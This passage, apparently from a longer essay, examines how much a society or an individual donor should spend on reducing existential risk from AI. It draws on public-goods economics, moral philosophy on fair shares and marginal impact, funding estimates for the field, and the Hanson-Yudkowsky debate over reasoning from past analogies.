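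They also think policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist policy. Concern for the distant future would then justify only a few extra measures, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. Someone who cares only about people now alive would therefore have one less reason to ignore the subject.

### Concrete deaths and uncertain dangers

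Lashkari praises Jones for taking on an important question with so little data, but he doubts that Covid is the right parallel. People could count the deaths from Covid and see what shops and airlines were losing. A catastrophe caused by AI is more speculative, and it is less clear what a government would get for its money.

He also suggests a comparison with climate change. Scientists can predict its course better than AI's, and the disasters it might cause are more concrete. The United States spends about 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of GDP on preventing or limiting it, which is far below Jones's averages but close to his minimum of 1 per cent. Like the Covid figure, though, this is a weak guide to the right amount, because a country may be spending too little or too much on climate change.

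Spending on safety is also hard to define. Jones assumes that people will develop AI anyway and asks what they should pay to make it safer. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. If a company delays a new system for six months to test it, the testers' wages may be small compared with what people lose by getting income and medical discoveries six months late. The economist Joshua Gans claims in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with superintelligent AI is to slow progress dramatically, and that this will not happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right, a budget for safety research would make little difference.

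In an earlier paper on the trade-off between growth and safety, Jones supposed that AI would raise economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everybody. Someone who values each doubling of consumption equally should accept a 33 per cent risk of extinction for that growth. If returns to wealth diminish more strongly, the acceptable risk drops to 2 per cent or less. But if AI also cured enough diseases to halve the death rate, even people with little use for more wealth would accept a risk of about 25 per cent, because from a selfish point of view dying of cancer is no different from being killed by AI.

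Anyone who accepts that last result will see a slowdown as having a serious drawback, because some people would die waiting for cures. Safety research that delays nothing doesn't have this drawback, so how much safety efforts are worth depends on how much of them consists of waiting.

Lashkari also questions the use of a single best guess when nobody knows the odds. A very cautious planner might judge every budget by its worst plausible case. If the only doubt were about the size of the risk, this planner would assume the highest plausible figure and spend more. But there is also doubt about whether the money does any good. The worst case for every budget is then that it achieves nothing, so the planner should spend nothing.

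Some of the uncertainty should shrink with time. Jones's model leaves this out because it has only one decision. Lashkari points to work in which people learn about a technology's dangers as they adopt it. A government in that position could begin with a moderate budget, spend much of it on finding out which safety measures work, and raise or lower it later. The smallpox programme adjusted its methods in much the same way. This approach would fail if the danger arrived before anybody had learned enough.

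### Whose lives people were protecting

A person who stayed at home in April 2020 made others somewhat safer and themselves a good deal safer, since avoiding a crowded shop reduced their chances of both spreading and catching the virus. Someone who contributes to AI safety gets only the benefit that everybody else receives.

Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, the economists Jones cites for the economic losses, studied why Americans stopped going out. According to NBER's *Consumers' Fear of Virus Outweighs Lockdown's Impact on Business*, they used mobile phone records of visits to 2.25 million businesses between 1 March and 16 May 2020. To keep the customers and the local epidemic similar, they compared businesses in the same commuting area but in counties with different legal restrictions.

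Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, report that customer visits fell by 60 percentage points, and that legal restrictions explained only 7 of them. People began staying away before the restrictions took effect, and visits fell further in counties with more Covid deaths. Customers also moved from large, busy shops to smaller, quieter ones of the same type. When states lifted their restrictions, visits recovered only modestly. These findings are what you would expect if people were mainly afraid of catching the virus.

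Other countries had similar experiences. *Japan's voluntary lockdown* describes how the Japanese government's requests to stay at home changed behaviour even though they had no legal force. It also cites a comparison showing that economic activity fell by similar amounts in Denmark, which imposed restrictions, and Sweden, which did not.

If legal orders accounted for the same share of lost GDP as of lost shop visits, they would explain less than half a percentage point of the 4 per cent. This is only an illustration, because shop visits are a poor measure of output. *Economics and economists during the COVID-19 pandemic* also warns that it is hard to separate what people chose from what governments imposed. People might well have worn masks without being told to, but they probably would not have locked down whole cities.

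People may also have taken voluntary precautions for the sake of others. Someone in good health may have stayed at home to protect a grandmother or a neighbour, and motives can't be inferred from the phone records. But self-interest would have been enough to justify the expense. The loss of 4 per cent of GDP was about $3,400 a person. At $10 million a life, paying that much is worthwhile if it cuts one's own risk of death by at least 0.034 percentage points, about a ninth of the 0.3 per cent mortality rate. A person who gives the same sum to AI safety hardly changes their own risk, so the Covid losses are weak evidence that people would give that much.

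The economist Judith Chevalier, who also responded to Jones, accepts that society should spend much more on the risk from AI. But in *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) points out that a government that paid for Covid vaccines could also give them to its own citizens first. No country can keep the benefits of preventing human extinction for itself, so she expects free riding, as Leigh does. Some countries might even develop AI faster while their rivals held back.

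She also doubts an assumption Jones has to make, that people value the survival of humanity at the sum of what they would pay to save each individual. By her rough calculation, American spending on asteroid defence implies a value of only about $750,000 for each American life, a tenth of the figure she takes from Jones. People may care less about extinction than he supposes, or they may find very small probabilities hard to judge. If the second explanation is right, the low spending on asteroids is a poor guide to what safety is worth.

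## From what a society should spend to what one person should give

Most of the past cases yield a figure for a whole group, such as the best height for a dike or the cost of ending smallpox, and so do estimates for AI. Growiec and Prettner calculate that a planner acting for society's good would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to eliminate the risk, even if it were as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun believes. An American who consumes $56,000 a year can't conclude from this that he should give $5,600 to a safety charity. Complete safety isn't available at that price, and his $5,600 alone would reduce the risk very little. Chevalier also expects countries to free-ride on one another's spending against extinction, and an individual has even more reason to do so.

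### Samuelson's condition

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson worked out when a society has enough of a public good. A loaf of bread feeds whoever buys it, so each buyer only has to compare the price with their own benefit. One more unit of a public good benefits everybody at once, so the benefits have to be added together. A society of n people should keep buying until

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

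where MB₁ is what one more unit is worth to person 1, and MC is what it costs. A selfish person who pays alone stops much earlier, when MB₁ = MC.

Bergstrom (2002), in *Allocation and Distribution*, a lecture for economics students, has an example with two people. Each gets a benefit of √Y from an amount Y of the public good, which costs 1 per unit. A little more of it is then worth 1/(2√Y) to each of them. Counting both benefits, the right amount is where

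2 × 1/(2√Y) = 1, so Y = 1

If one of them pays and counts only their own benefit,

1/(2√Y) = 1, so Y = 1/4

Once one person has supplied a quarter of a unit, the other has no reason to add anything. With n such people, the right amount is n²/4 units if they can afford it, but a selfish payer still stops at 1/4. For 100 people, the right amount is 2,500 units.

To use the condition, a planner has to know what the good is worth to everybody. Economic Sociology & Political Economy's *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017) quotes Samuelson's warning that each person has a selfish interest in giving "false signals", by pretending to want the good less than they do. One advantage of the value of a statistical life is that economists estimate it largely from choices, such as taking a dangerous job for higher pay, where people get the safety they pay for and gain nothing by hiding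 how much they want it.

The right amount can also depend on who has the money. In another of Bergstrom's examples, Claude cares more about the public good than Dorothy does. The best amount is half of their joint wealth if Dorothy has all the private goods, three-fifths if they have equal amounts, and two-thirds if Claude has everything. Jones's model contains only one typical person, so it cannot show whether the share a country should spend on safety depends on how equal the country is.

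### One American who pays alone

In Jones's model, the risk of extinction depends on how much people spend in total. The model uses one typical person to represent the whole country, which is fine for setting a national budget but hides the difference between paying along with everyone else and paying alone.

With his rounded baseline figures, the first dollar from each person buys that person safety worth about 3 dollars. If only one of 330 million Americans pays, the risk falls by a 330-millionth as much, and the donor gets back

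3 / 330,000,000 ≈ 0.000000009 dollars

A selfish person would have to give more than a million dollars to get one cent's worth of safety for himself, so he should give nothing. Jones does not make this calculation, but it follows from his formula.

The figure of 3 is also too high, because Jones counts only one year of costs. With all ten years included, the first dollar returns about 40 cents if the initial risk is 1 per cent and about 2 dollars if it is 5 per cent. This matters a good deal to an altruist, though not to a selfish person, who gives nothing in any case. If the altruist counts every American as much as herself and thinks the risk is 1 per cent, her dollar does 40 cents' worth of good and she should keep it. If she counts all 8 billion people alive, 24 times as many, and values their lives at the same rate, the same dollar does about 10 dollars' worth of good.

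Most people are somewhere between the two. Suppose a woman cares about each stranger a thousandth as much as about herself, and the risk is 5 per cent. If she gave a dollar, it would do 2 dollars' worth of good for other Americans, which she values at a fifth of a cent, so she keeps it. To give on her own, she would have to care about strangers at least half as much as about herself. But she should vote for a tax that takes a dollar from everyone, because she would pay 1 dollar and get 2 dollars' worth of safety. She can do this without hypocrisy even though she wouldn't give the dollar on her own.

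*Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, uses the term "moral public goods" for things that people want for moral reasons, and includes the reduction of existential risk among them. Even people who sincerely want such a good would rather others paid for it. Forethought therefore favours taxes, and doubts that social pressure works in groups larger than hundreds or thousands. But taxes need agreement, and a commenter on *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons* observes that people can hardly agree to penalise those who add to a danger if they disagree about whether it exists.

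### A thousand activists

The prospects for one person look very different if the work is cheap and few people do it. Suppose that 1,000 activists can together raise the chance of a good Singularity from 0.1 to 0.2, and that one of them, Anna, is average. Her share is

(0.2 − 0.1) / 1,000 = 0.0001

If she values her own life at $10 million, this is worth $1,000 to her. If she counts all 8 billion people equally, it comes to 800,000 expected lives.

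A thousand dollars might repay her for a couple of weekends, but not for a career. A selfish person would take part only if a good outcome were worth at least 10,000 times what he gave up. Some people who expect the Singularity think it might be. One commenter on *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons* suggests that somebody who hoped to live for an extremely long time afterwards could have selfish reasons to help, though he adds that such a person might do better to concentrate on staying safe until then.

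The altruist's figure of 800,000 lives depends on a very optimistic assumption about how much activists can reduce the risk. If the activists cost $100,000 each and need a year, they remove 10 percentage points of risk for $100 million. In Jones's baseline, the country spends a year's GDP, about $28 trillion, to remove a quarter of a percentage point. The activists are therefore about 11 million times as effective per dollar. Nobody has measured either figure, and what one person should do depends far more on which is closer to the truth than on any principle for dividing the work.

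Even if the total is right, Anna's equal share may not be what she adds. That depends on how the result changes with the number of people, as these versions of the example show:

| How the result depends on numbers | What the 1,000th activist adds | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone adds the same amount | 0.0001 | 800,000 |
| Each has a separate small chance of solving the problem | 0.000095 | 760,000 |
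| The gain grows with the square root of the number | 0.00005 | 400,000 |
| Each doubling of the number adds the same gain | 0.000014 | 115,000 |
| The effort fails without all 1,000, and the other 999 take part | 0.1 | 800 million |
| 999 are enough | 0 | 0 |

Activists also differ in how much they achieve. If the ten best produce half the gain, each of those ten adds 0.005, or 40 million expected lives, and each of the others adds about 0.00005. So nearly all activists add less than the average, and a few add much more.

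The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a more basic objection to equal division in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), arguing that what counts is the difference your action makes. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped, and it takes four people to raise the lift that will save them. You could be one of the four, or you could save ten other people elsewhere by yourself, in which case a fifth person would take your place at the lift. You should go, because 110 people would then live instead of 100. But if each of the four gets credit for 25 miners, you would wrongly conclude that you should stay, since 25 is more than 10.

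The same is true of Anna's job. If the charity would otherwise hire somebody 90 per cent as good, she would add only a tenth of her share, or 80,000 expected lives, by taking it. She would also have to count whatever good the other candidate would do elsewhere.

### What a person owes

Suppose Anna knows what another dollar or hour would achieve. How much should she give? In the village that needed a well, 40 of the 100 households refused to pay, but the other 60 could still build it for $167 each instead of $100. Philosophers disagree about whether those 60 would be morally obliged to pay the extra $67.

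In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), Liam Murphy argues that doing good is a project people share, and that nobody has to sacrifice more than they would if everyone did their part. On his view, the 60 households each owe only $100, and the 40 who refused are to blame if the village goes without water. He still thinks people should do as much good as they can within that limit on sacrifice.

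Once there is a budget for AI safety, a fair share is easy to calculate if people pay in proportion to income. If the country spent Jones's $100 billion a year, a third of 1 per cent of GDP, someone who earns $60,000 would owe $200. Shares could instead depend on how much each person benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* describes a tax that charges each citizen what one more unit of the good is worth to them. A 25-year-old, with more years of life to lose, might then owe more than an 80-year-old. But the government would need to know what safety was worth to each person, so Samuelson's problem of false signals would arise again.

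A person does not necessarily owe the $200 to AI safety, because Murphy's limit applies to everything they do for others, and AI is one cause among many. Someone who gives their whole fair share to malaria nets has reached that limit, provided the nets do at least as much good as giving to AI safety would.

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), an article about refugees from Bengal, Peter Singer had already rejected an argument very like Murphy's. The argument was that if everyone in his position gave £5, the refugees would have enough, so he owed only £5. Singer replied that this shows only that he would owe £5 if everyone else gave too. Since they don't, another pound from him still relieves a great deal of suffering. His own principle is that people should prevent something very bad whenever they can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance.

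The hardest case for Murphy has two children drowning in a pond with two adults beside it. One adult walks away. The other saves one child, which is his fair share, and could easily save the second. Hardly anyone thinks he is allowed to leave. Murphy can answer that a man who could watch the second child drown must be appallingly callous, even if he has done his fair share, but most people would say that he also did something wrong. The fair-share view is more plausible when the extra sacrifice is large and open-ended, as it would be for a few thousand donors trying to make up a national shortfall of $100 billion.

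Singer's principle requires people to compare a gift to AI safety with the best alternative, so it doesn't necessarily require them to give to AI safety either. Neither view supports Fox, who argued from what most people had given. Murphy's limit is what people would have given if everyone had done their part, which for the Cold War may have been far more than nothing.

On the marginal view, a small donor usually has no reason to divide a gift between causes. If AI safety is the best use of her first $100, it's almost certainly still the best use of her tenth $100, because $900 won't noticeably change a field that spends millions. Donors also have less reason than investors to spread their risk, though some people would prefer to. Suppose one charity reliably produces a year of healthy life per dollar, and another has a 1.1 per cent chance of producing 100 years per dollar and otherwise produces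 nothing. The second does slightly more good on average, at 1.1 years per dollar. An investor facing such odds might divide his money because he has to live on the result, whereas a donor's gift is a tiny part of what other people receive. She may still reasonably distrust a figure as precise as 1.1 per cent.

### Whether one contribution makes a difference

Some philosophers would reject all of these calculations. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong imagines going for a drive, just for fun, in a car that burns a lot of petrol. Climate change will harm people, but he argues that it will harm them just as much if he stays at home, and he can find no moral principle that makes the drive wrong. He thinks governments have to solve the problem and citizens should press them to do so. A donor could reason the same way about giving $50 to AI safety, since the money will almost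 certainly not change whether humanity survives.

The same objection applies to his advice to press governments, because one more letter or vote rarely changes a law. If people have a duty to write the letter anyway, the fact that one contribution probably changes nothing is not enough to excuse them from giving.

Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) offers the standard reply. Imagine a butcher who orders chickens in batches of 25, placing a new order each time he has sold 25. Most customers make no difference to the number of chickens killed, but one in 25 causes the death of 25 more. A customer who doesn't know where in the batch he comes therefore causes, on average,

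1/25 × 25 = 1 death

A safety charity may likewise hire another researcher for every $150,000 it receives. A $50 gift has a 1 in 3,000 chance of being the one that completes the $150,000, so on average it pays for $50 of research. Parfit had already called it a mistake to ignore small chances when the stakes are high. Anna's chance of 1 in 10,000 is small, but multiplying it by 8 billion gives 800,000.

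Mark Budolfson objects in *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism* (2019) that the chance may be much smaller than 1 in 25. Shops throw food away and suppliers keep reserves, so one customer's decision may almost never affect the farm. An average gives the effect of one purchase only if every purchase is about equally likely to trigger an order.

Charities can have reserves of this kind as well. If a foundation has promised to make up whatever a charity fails to raise, a gift of $50 saves the foundation $50 and changes nothing at the charity, so its value depends on what the foundation does with the money. Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian modelled a similar effect in *On the private provision of public goods*. In their model, a small transfer of wealth between people who all contribute leaves total contributions unchanged, because those who gain money give that much more and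 those who lose it give that much less. They also analysed how far government spending "crowds out" private gifts. Donors may therefore want to find out who would have paid otherwise.

Julia Nefsky argued against Kagan in 2011 that there may be no decisive step. Parfit described 10,000 wounded men dying of thirst in a desert and 10,000 people who each have a pint of water to pour into a cart that will serve all the men. Each pint gives each man a ten-thousandth of a pint, which he can't notice. Kagan thinks that at some point one more pint must make a noticeable difference, since the whole cartload does. Nefsky replied that this does not follow, because a man can go from terribly thirsty to comfortable without any single drop making a noticeable difference.

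Her own solution, in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), is that an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it, as long as the outcome might still not happen because too few people act that way. By this test, a donor helps by giving to a half-funded project but not by giving to one that already has all the money it can use.

Kagan's argument is easier to apply to extinction than to thirst, because extinction either happens or doesn't, and its probability can fall by any amount, however small. With 8 billion people alive, lowering that probability by 1 in 8 billion saves one life in expectation, even if nobody could notice the change. Budolfson's objection is more serious for donors, because it concerns facts about funding that they can often find out by asking.

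John Broome gives a different reply on climate change in *Against Denialism* (2019). The atmosphere is so sensitive that a single drive will alter the weather many years later, so Sinnott-Armstrong cannot know that his Sunday drive harms nobody. The drive may even prevent a storm somewhere. But more greenhouse gas makes things worse on average, and someone deciding in advance whether to drive should judge by that average.

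There is no equally good reason to think that another dollar for AI safety helps on average. In a LessWrong discussion of *The mind-killer*, one commenter listed the prohibition of alcohol and drugs and several other policies that seem not to have prevented what they were meant to. Another, who assumed by default that actions meant to prevent something make it less likely, answered that politics had distorted those efforts and that careful people could do better. Perhaps they can, but a donor needs some evidence that a particular group does.

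### Equal money and unequal work

In the same discussion, somebody asked what would happen if every farmer quit farming to study AI at university, and the answer is that everyone would starve. A person might do more for the future by writing billing software for health insurers, since ordinary work like this helps keep society rich and orderly enough to pay specialists to study its risks.

The farmer example refutes the idea that everybody owes an equal share of the work. It does not show that nobody should change jobs, because one more person could leave farming without causing a famine. Replying to the example around 2009, a commenter estimated that perhaps a few hundred people were working seriously on existential risk, so one more could make a large difference.

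Money allows people with different skills to contribute. Suppose a programmer would be a quarter as productive at safety research as a specialist who costs $100,000 a year. If she keeps her job and gives $25,000 a year, she funds as much research as she could have done herself. If she can give $50,000, she funds twice as much. Dutch farmers similarly began to pay a levy instead of repairing their own stretches of dike.

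How much extra donations achieve depends on whether money or talent is scarcer, and people in the field have argued about that for years. A commenter on *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden* claimed that the hard part was finding ten capable researchers, who would do the work with or without a salary. He thought Yudkowsky could have worked on his ideas alongside a day job, as Einstein did at the patent office. Yudkowsky answered that he could not have done both. Another participant, Wei Dai, pointed out that researchers have several interests and may drift towards the ones that pay. Some people will do research unpaid, but it would be strange to rely on that for a problem this serious. If good candidates are scarce, though, extra donations may achieve little until somebody has trained more of them.

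Equal shares are not equal sacrifices either, since $200 means more to a cleaner than to a surgeon. This is one reason to set shares by income. *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden* argues that giving can also strain relationships. The benefits are spread over billions of people who will never thank the donor, while friends and family, who lose some of the donor's time and money, may resent it or think the donor is odd. The paper's evidence is mostly personal experience, and several readers replied that a donor could find friends who approved. A community of donors can reward giving with company and respect, which, unlike a public good, it can withhold from people who don't take part. The March of Dimes had this advantage nationwide, since almost everyone approved of giving to it.

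### How many people and how much money

McAleese estimated in September 2025 that about 1,100 people were working full-time on AI safety, with about 600 on technical research and 500 on policy and other work. He had counted about 400 in 2022. The number has probably risen since September 2025, but even if it has doubled, it is closer to Anna's 1,000 activists than to the millions who supported nuclear disarmament.

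Total spending is harder to establish because AI companies don't generally publish what they spend on safety. If each of the 1,100 people costs $200,000 a year in pay and overheads, the total is about $220 million, not counting the computers they use. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar claim in its title. Three OOMs, or orders of magnitude, is a factor of a thousand. If the target is the 1 per cent of GDP that Jones recommends, about $310 billion, present spending would be below $310 million, or less than a dollar for each American.

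A shortfall of this size shows that the field is neglected, but not that the next dollar will do much good. A commenter on the post asked how much risk each dollar removes, a figure any such estimate has to assume. He also feared that a "tsunami of money" of around $100 billion a year might do net harm, noting that many people in the field already accuse one another of increasing the danger. At $200,000 each, $100 billion would pay for 500,000 people, more than 450 times the number McAleese counted. Nobody could train and supervise that many people within a few years. But his worry is mainly about very large budgets, and has little bearing on whether the field could use another few million dollars.

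For an ordinary donor, the useful comparison is with the charities that Newberry says can save a life for about $3,500. Another $220 million, enough to double the estimated spending for a year, would save about 63,000 lives if it went to them. To do as much for people now alive, the same money spent on AI safety would have to lower the chance that everybody dies by

63,000 / 8,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 127,000

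If the risk is 1 per cent, that means removing less than a thousandth of it.

At the effectiveness Jones assumes, $220 million would fall far short of this bar, lowering the risk by only about 1 in 37 million. That is about $1 million for each life saved, which is well worth paying for a government that values a life at $10 million, but nearly 300 times what the best charities need. Jones chose his figure for a programme that might take up a large part of the economy, whereas the first few hundred million dollars should fund the most promising work and so do more per dollar. A donor who counts only people now alive should therefore prefer AI safety if she thinks her dollars are at least 300 times as effective as those in his model. The multiple can be much lower if she also counts future generations.

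## Which shared features make a comparison informative

Nobody has measured how much a dollar of AI safety work achieves, so people rely on comparisons with earlier dangers. Fox concluded from the Cold War that a person doesn't need to give anything, but Jones concluded from Covid that a country might give up several per cent of its income. Choosing between these conclusions requires a way to tell which similarities matter.

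### Why counting similarities fails

John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance between two cases makes a further resemblance a little more probable, unless we know it to be irrelevant. Textbooks turn this into advice to add up the similarities and subtract the differences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on analogy, the philosopher Paul Bartha gives an example where this advice leads to an absurd conclusion. Being the same colour, for swans, follows the same logical rules as being the same length, for lines. For instance, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that lines of the same length do.

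The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a better test in 1966. Under her test, a comparison supports its conclusion only if the features the two cases share were causally linked to the outcome in the past case, and the present case lacks nothing essential to that link. For instance, physicists once explained the conduction of heat by comparing heat to a fluid, which keeps the same total quantity as it flows. Hesse thought the comparison was no longer acceptable once they discovered that the total quantity of heat does not stay the same.

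Her causal requirement is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metal. Pointed metal attracted the electricity, so he predicted that it would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction. People reasoning about extinction can't test their predictions by experiment, as Franklin proposed to do.

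Bartha therefore requires a clear connection in the past case between the shared features and the outcome, whether a cause, a strong correlation or a mathematical proof. There must also be reason to think the same connection could hold in the present case, with no critical difference that would break it.

Courts also compare cases by the features that matter to the legal question, even when the objects involved look very different. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The manufacturer could have foreseen that carelessness might hurt someone, and the consumer had no chance to inspect the contents. A later court applied the principle to a firm whose bad repair made a lift collapse. Although a crane looks more like a lift than a bottle does, another court refused to apply the principle to a workman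 injured by a faulty crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the faults.

A similarity can even count against the conclusion. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that there might be simple life on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica, but the argument is stronger for that period because cold makes life harder.

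Fox's argument fails the first step of Bartha's test because nothing connects most people's failure to give with the fall in the nuclear danger. The Cold War and the Singularity both involve a threat of extinction and warnings from specialists, but such similarities do not supply that connection, however many there are.

Szilárd's attempt to keep fission secret supports a better inference, because the features it shares with an agreement among AI companies to pause are the ones that made secrecy fail. Joliot-Curie gained by publishing, and nobody could punish him. A pause agreement will probably fail too if one company can gain by breaking it without a penalty.

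A critic of this inference would have to find an important difference between the two cases. Perhaps outsiders could monitor a pause more easily than physicists could keep a secret, because training the most advanced models takes enormous computers. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. The disagreement is then about how easily outsiders could monitor a pause, which people can investigate.

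### Reminders that should not matter

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested whether irrelevant similarities affect people's judgement. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), he asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary players. Some descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position, and those players got higher ratings.

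He then asked 42 political science students for advice on an imaginary international crisis, and put irrelevant reminders of either Munich or Vietnam into the description. People usually remember the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France gave way to Hitler, as a warning against appeasing an aggressor, and Vietnam as a warning against joining a distant war. The reminders changed the students' advice.

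The groups were small, and a government in a real crisis would have more information and more at stake. But experience judging players for a living did not protect the coaches and sportswriters.

The phrase "Manhattan Project" may have a similar effect in arguments about AI. In *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* (Issues in Science and Technology), the historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser observe that some people hear the phrase as a call for a large, coordinated effort, and others as a call for strict control of information. In 2024 a commission advising the United States Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build machines with general human-level intelligence. A useful check is to replace the famous name with a description of what happened. The commission would then be recommending that a government imitate a race against a rival that turned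 out to be far behind, in which spies passed the results to another rival.

People who play down the danger from AI also use loaded comparisons, such as saying that worrying about it is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quote a reply that identifies the critical difference, which is that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies and governments are already putting huge resources into more capable AI. A closer comparison, also from the reply, is a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there. But this exaggerates the neglect of safety, since some people do work on AI safety.

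### Whether the past can guide forecasts of something new

Some people doubt that any past case can tell us much about the Singularity, because nothing like it has happened. The economist Robin Hanson debated this with Yudkowsky on a blog in late 2008, and MIRI later published their posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

In Hanson's view, long periods of steady growth had ended in a few sudden jumps: the appearance of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He thought another jump might come within a century, after which the economy could double every week to month. But he put the chance that a single AI written by programmers would suddenly become overwhelmingly powerful below 1 per cent. He took Yudkowsky's figure to be above 10 per cent.

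One of Hanson's reasons was the career of Douglas Engelbart, who planned in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build still better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and an early form of the web. If a small group could ever improve its own tools fast enough to leave everyone else behind, Engelbart's team had a good chance of doing it. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community.

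Yudkowsky distrusted forecasts that extend a past pattern without asking what caused it. Hanson replied in a post called *Abstraction, Not Analogy* that the choice is between abstractions, each of which ignores some details and keeps others. Whether a comparison is good depends on its purpose. A hammer's weight and volume matter for carrying it, while its colour and texture matter for displaying it on a wall, so comparing it with a mask helps with decorating but not with packing. Hanson preferred the concepts of growth economics because thousands of researchers had tested them over decades on systems whose growth depends on knowledge.

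Yudkowsky (2008), in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, replied that he found it "flabbergasting" to compare Engelbart's mouse to a machine that improves itself. He argued that the choice of category can settle the question in advance. Anyone who groups human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI together has nearly concluded that the next jump will resemble the others, and he asked what justified the grouping. We can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, or because of how it acts on nerves and muscles. The second method can work even for a poison nobody has drunk before, so it can also be used for other new things.

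He had already made a similar point about Moore's law, the observation that the power of computer chips grows at a steady exponential rate. Human engineers produced that pattern, and he saw no reason for the old rate to continue if machines that think a million times faster take over the engineering. He would predict only that progress would speed up, not by how much. Similarly, nobody who knew only stars and rocks could have used a similar earlier event to predict life, because there was none.

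Yudkowsky and Hanson were closer than the tone of their posts suggests. Yudkowsky thought that for ordinary projects, which tend to overrun for similar reasons, the record of earlier projects was a better guide than a detailed plan. Hanson thought there was a 25 to 50 percent chance that his series of jumps would not continue roughly as before.

Hanson's best point is that nobody can reason about a new event without ideas taken from old ones, and that tested ideas deserve more trust than private ones. Yudkowsky's best point is that a pattern lasts only as long as its causes do. Neither method produced a good forecast of how AI would develop. Hanson expected scientists to succeed first by copying human brains into computers, and Yudkowsky expected programmers to write an intelligent machine directly. Instead, deep learning, which trains systems on huge amounts of data, has dominated the field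 for at least a decade, as Rendall and colleagues describe.

Past cases are useful evidence for a potential contributor where the causes behind them will stay the same. Free riding comes from human incentives, which will be much the same until the Singularity, as will the reasons why laboratories compete and donors prefer visible victims. Past cases are therefore good evidence about all three behaviours. They are poor evidence about how a superintelligent machine would behave, or how likely it is to kill everyone, because no earlier danger came from anything like such a machine.

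### Why several cases can be better than one

An article in Issues in Science and Technology compares AI with nuclear secrecy, recombinant DNA and the polygraph (lie detector). It accepts that no past case matches AI perfectly, but argues that looking at these three together can show what is realistic.

The public debate over recombinant DNA continued after Asilomar, where the story usually stops. On the evening in June 1976 when the National Institutes of Health announced its guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on experiments at Harvard and MIT. A local board then met twice a week through the autumn, while scientists explained their plans to people outside the field. In February 1977 the city passed its own rules, which were stricter than the federal ones and included regular inspections. Several other cities held similar debates. Citizens contributed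 a good deal of time in these years, although Asilomar on its own suggests that scientists can handle a danger while the public does nothing.

The polygraph came into use with almost no oversight. John Larson, a police officer and physiology student, first used his machine on a real crime in 1921, to look for a diamond thief among 90 women in a boarding house. Newspapers called it a lie detector. Judges mostly refused to accept its results, but employers started using it. A 1983 government report found little scientific evidence that it worked, and estimated that Americans outside the federal government took more than a million tests a year.

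Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude from these cases that scientists' attempts to police themselves are never enough. Three cases can support such a claim much more strongly than one. Suppose a reader begins by thinking it as likely to be true as false, so that the odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that each case is twice as likely to have gone as it did if the claim is true. If the cases are independent, the odds become

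1 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1

which is a probability of about 89 per cent. If the three cases really tell the reader the same thing, the odds are only 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. And if a historian picked the cases because they fitted the claim, even that is too high.

Adding more cases gives little further evidence that humanity will survive the next danger, because nobody would be left to study a case in which it died out.

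Using several cases can also help, since each can answer a different question. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with nuclear weapons to understand its risks, with the Industrial Revolution to understand its effect on work, and with earlier computing to understand how it spreads. The paper also says the nuclear comparison is limited, because a bomb needs rare materials and complex plants, whereas people can copy a released AI model cheaply.

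His more general claim is less convincing. He lists upheavals from the invention of writing to the internet and argues that societies eventually learned to govern all of them. But humans were the most intelligent participants in every one, so Yudkowsky's objection about causes applies.

### The features that affect contributions

The table compares the cases on seven features that bear on how much a person should contribute. Each row describes the situation at the date given.

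| Case | Kind of public good | Basis for the probability | Source of the danger | Remedy known? | Does effort protect the giver? | Second chance? | Effort already under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear disarmament, 1983 | Mutual restraint | Judgement | Governments that wanted the weapons | Disputed | Only as one of billions | Perhaps not | Millions of supporters |
| Dutch dikes, 1953 | Aggregate effort | Tide records | The sea | Yes | Yes, along with neighbours | Yes | Compulsory levies |
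| Smallpox, 1967 | Weakest link | Case reports | A virus | Yes | Yes, through vaccination | Yes | National vaccination and a small WHO team |
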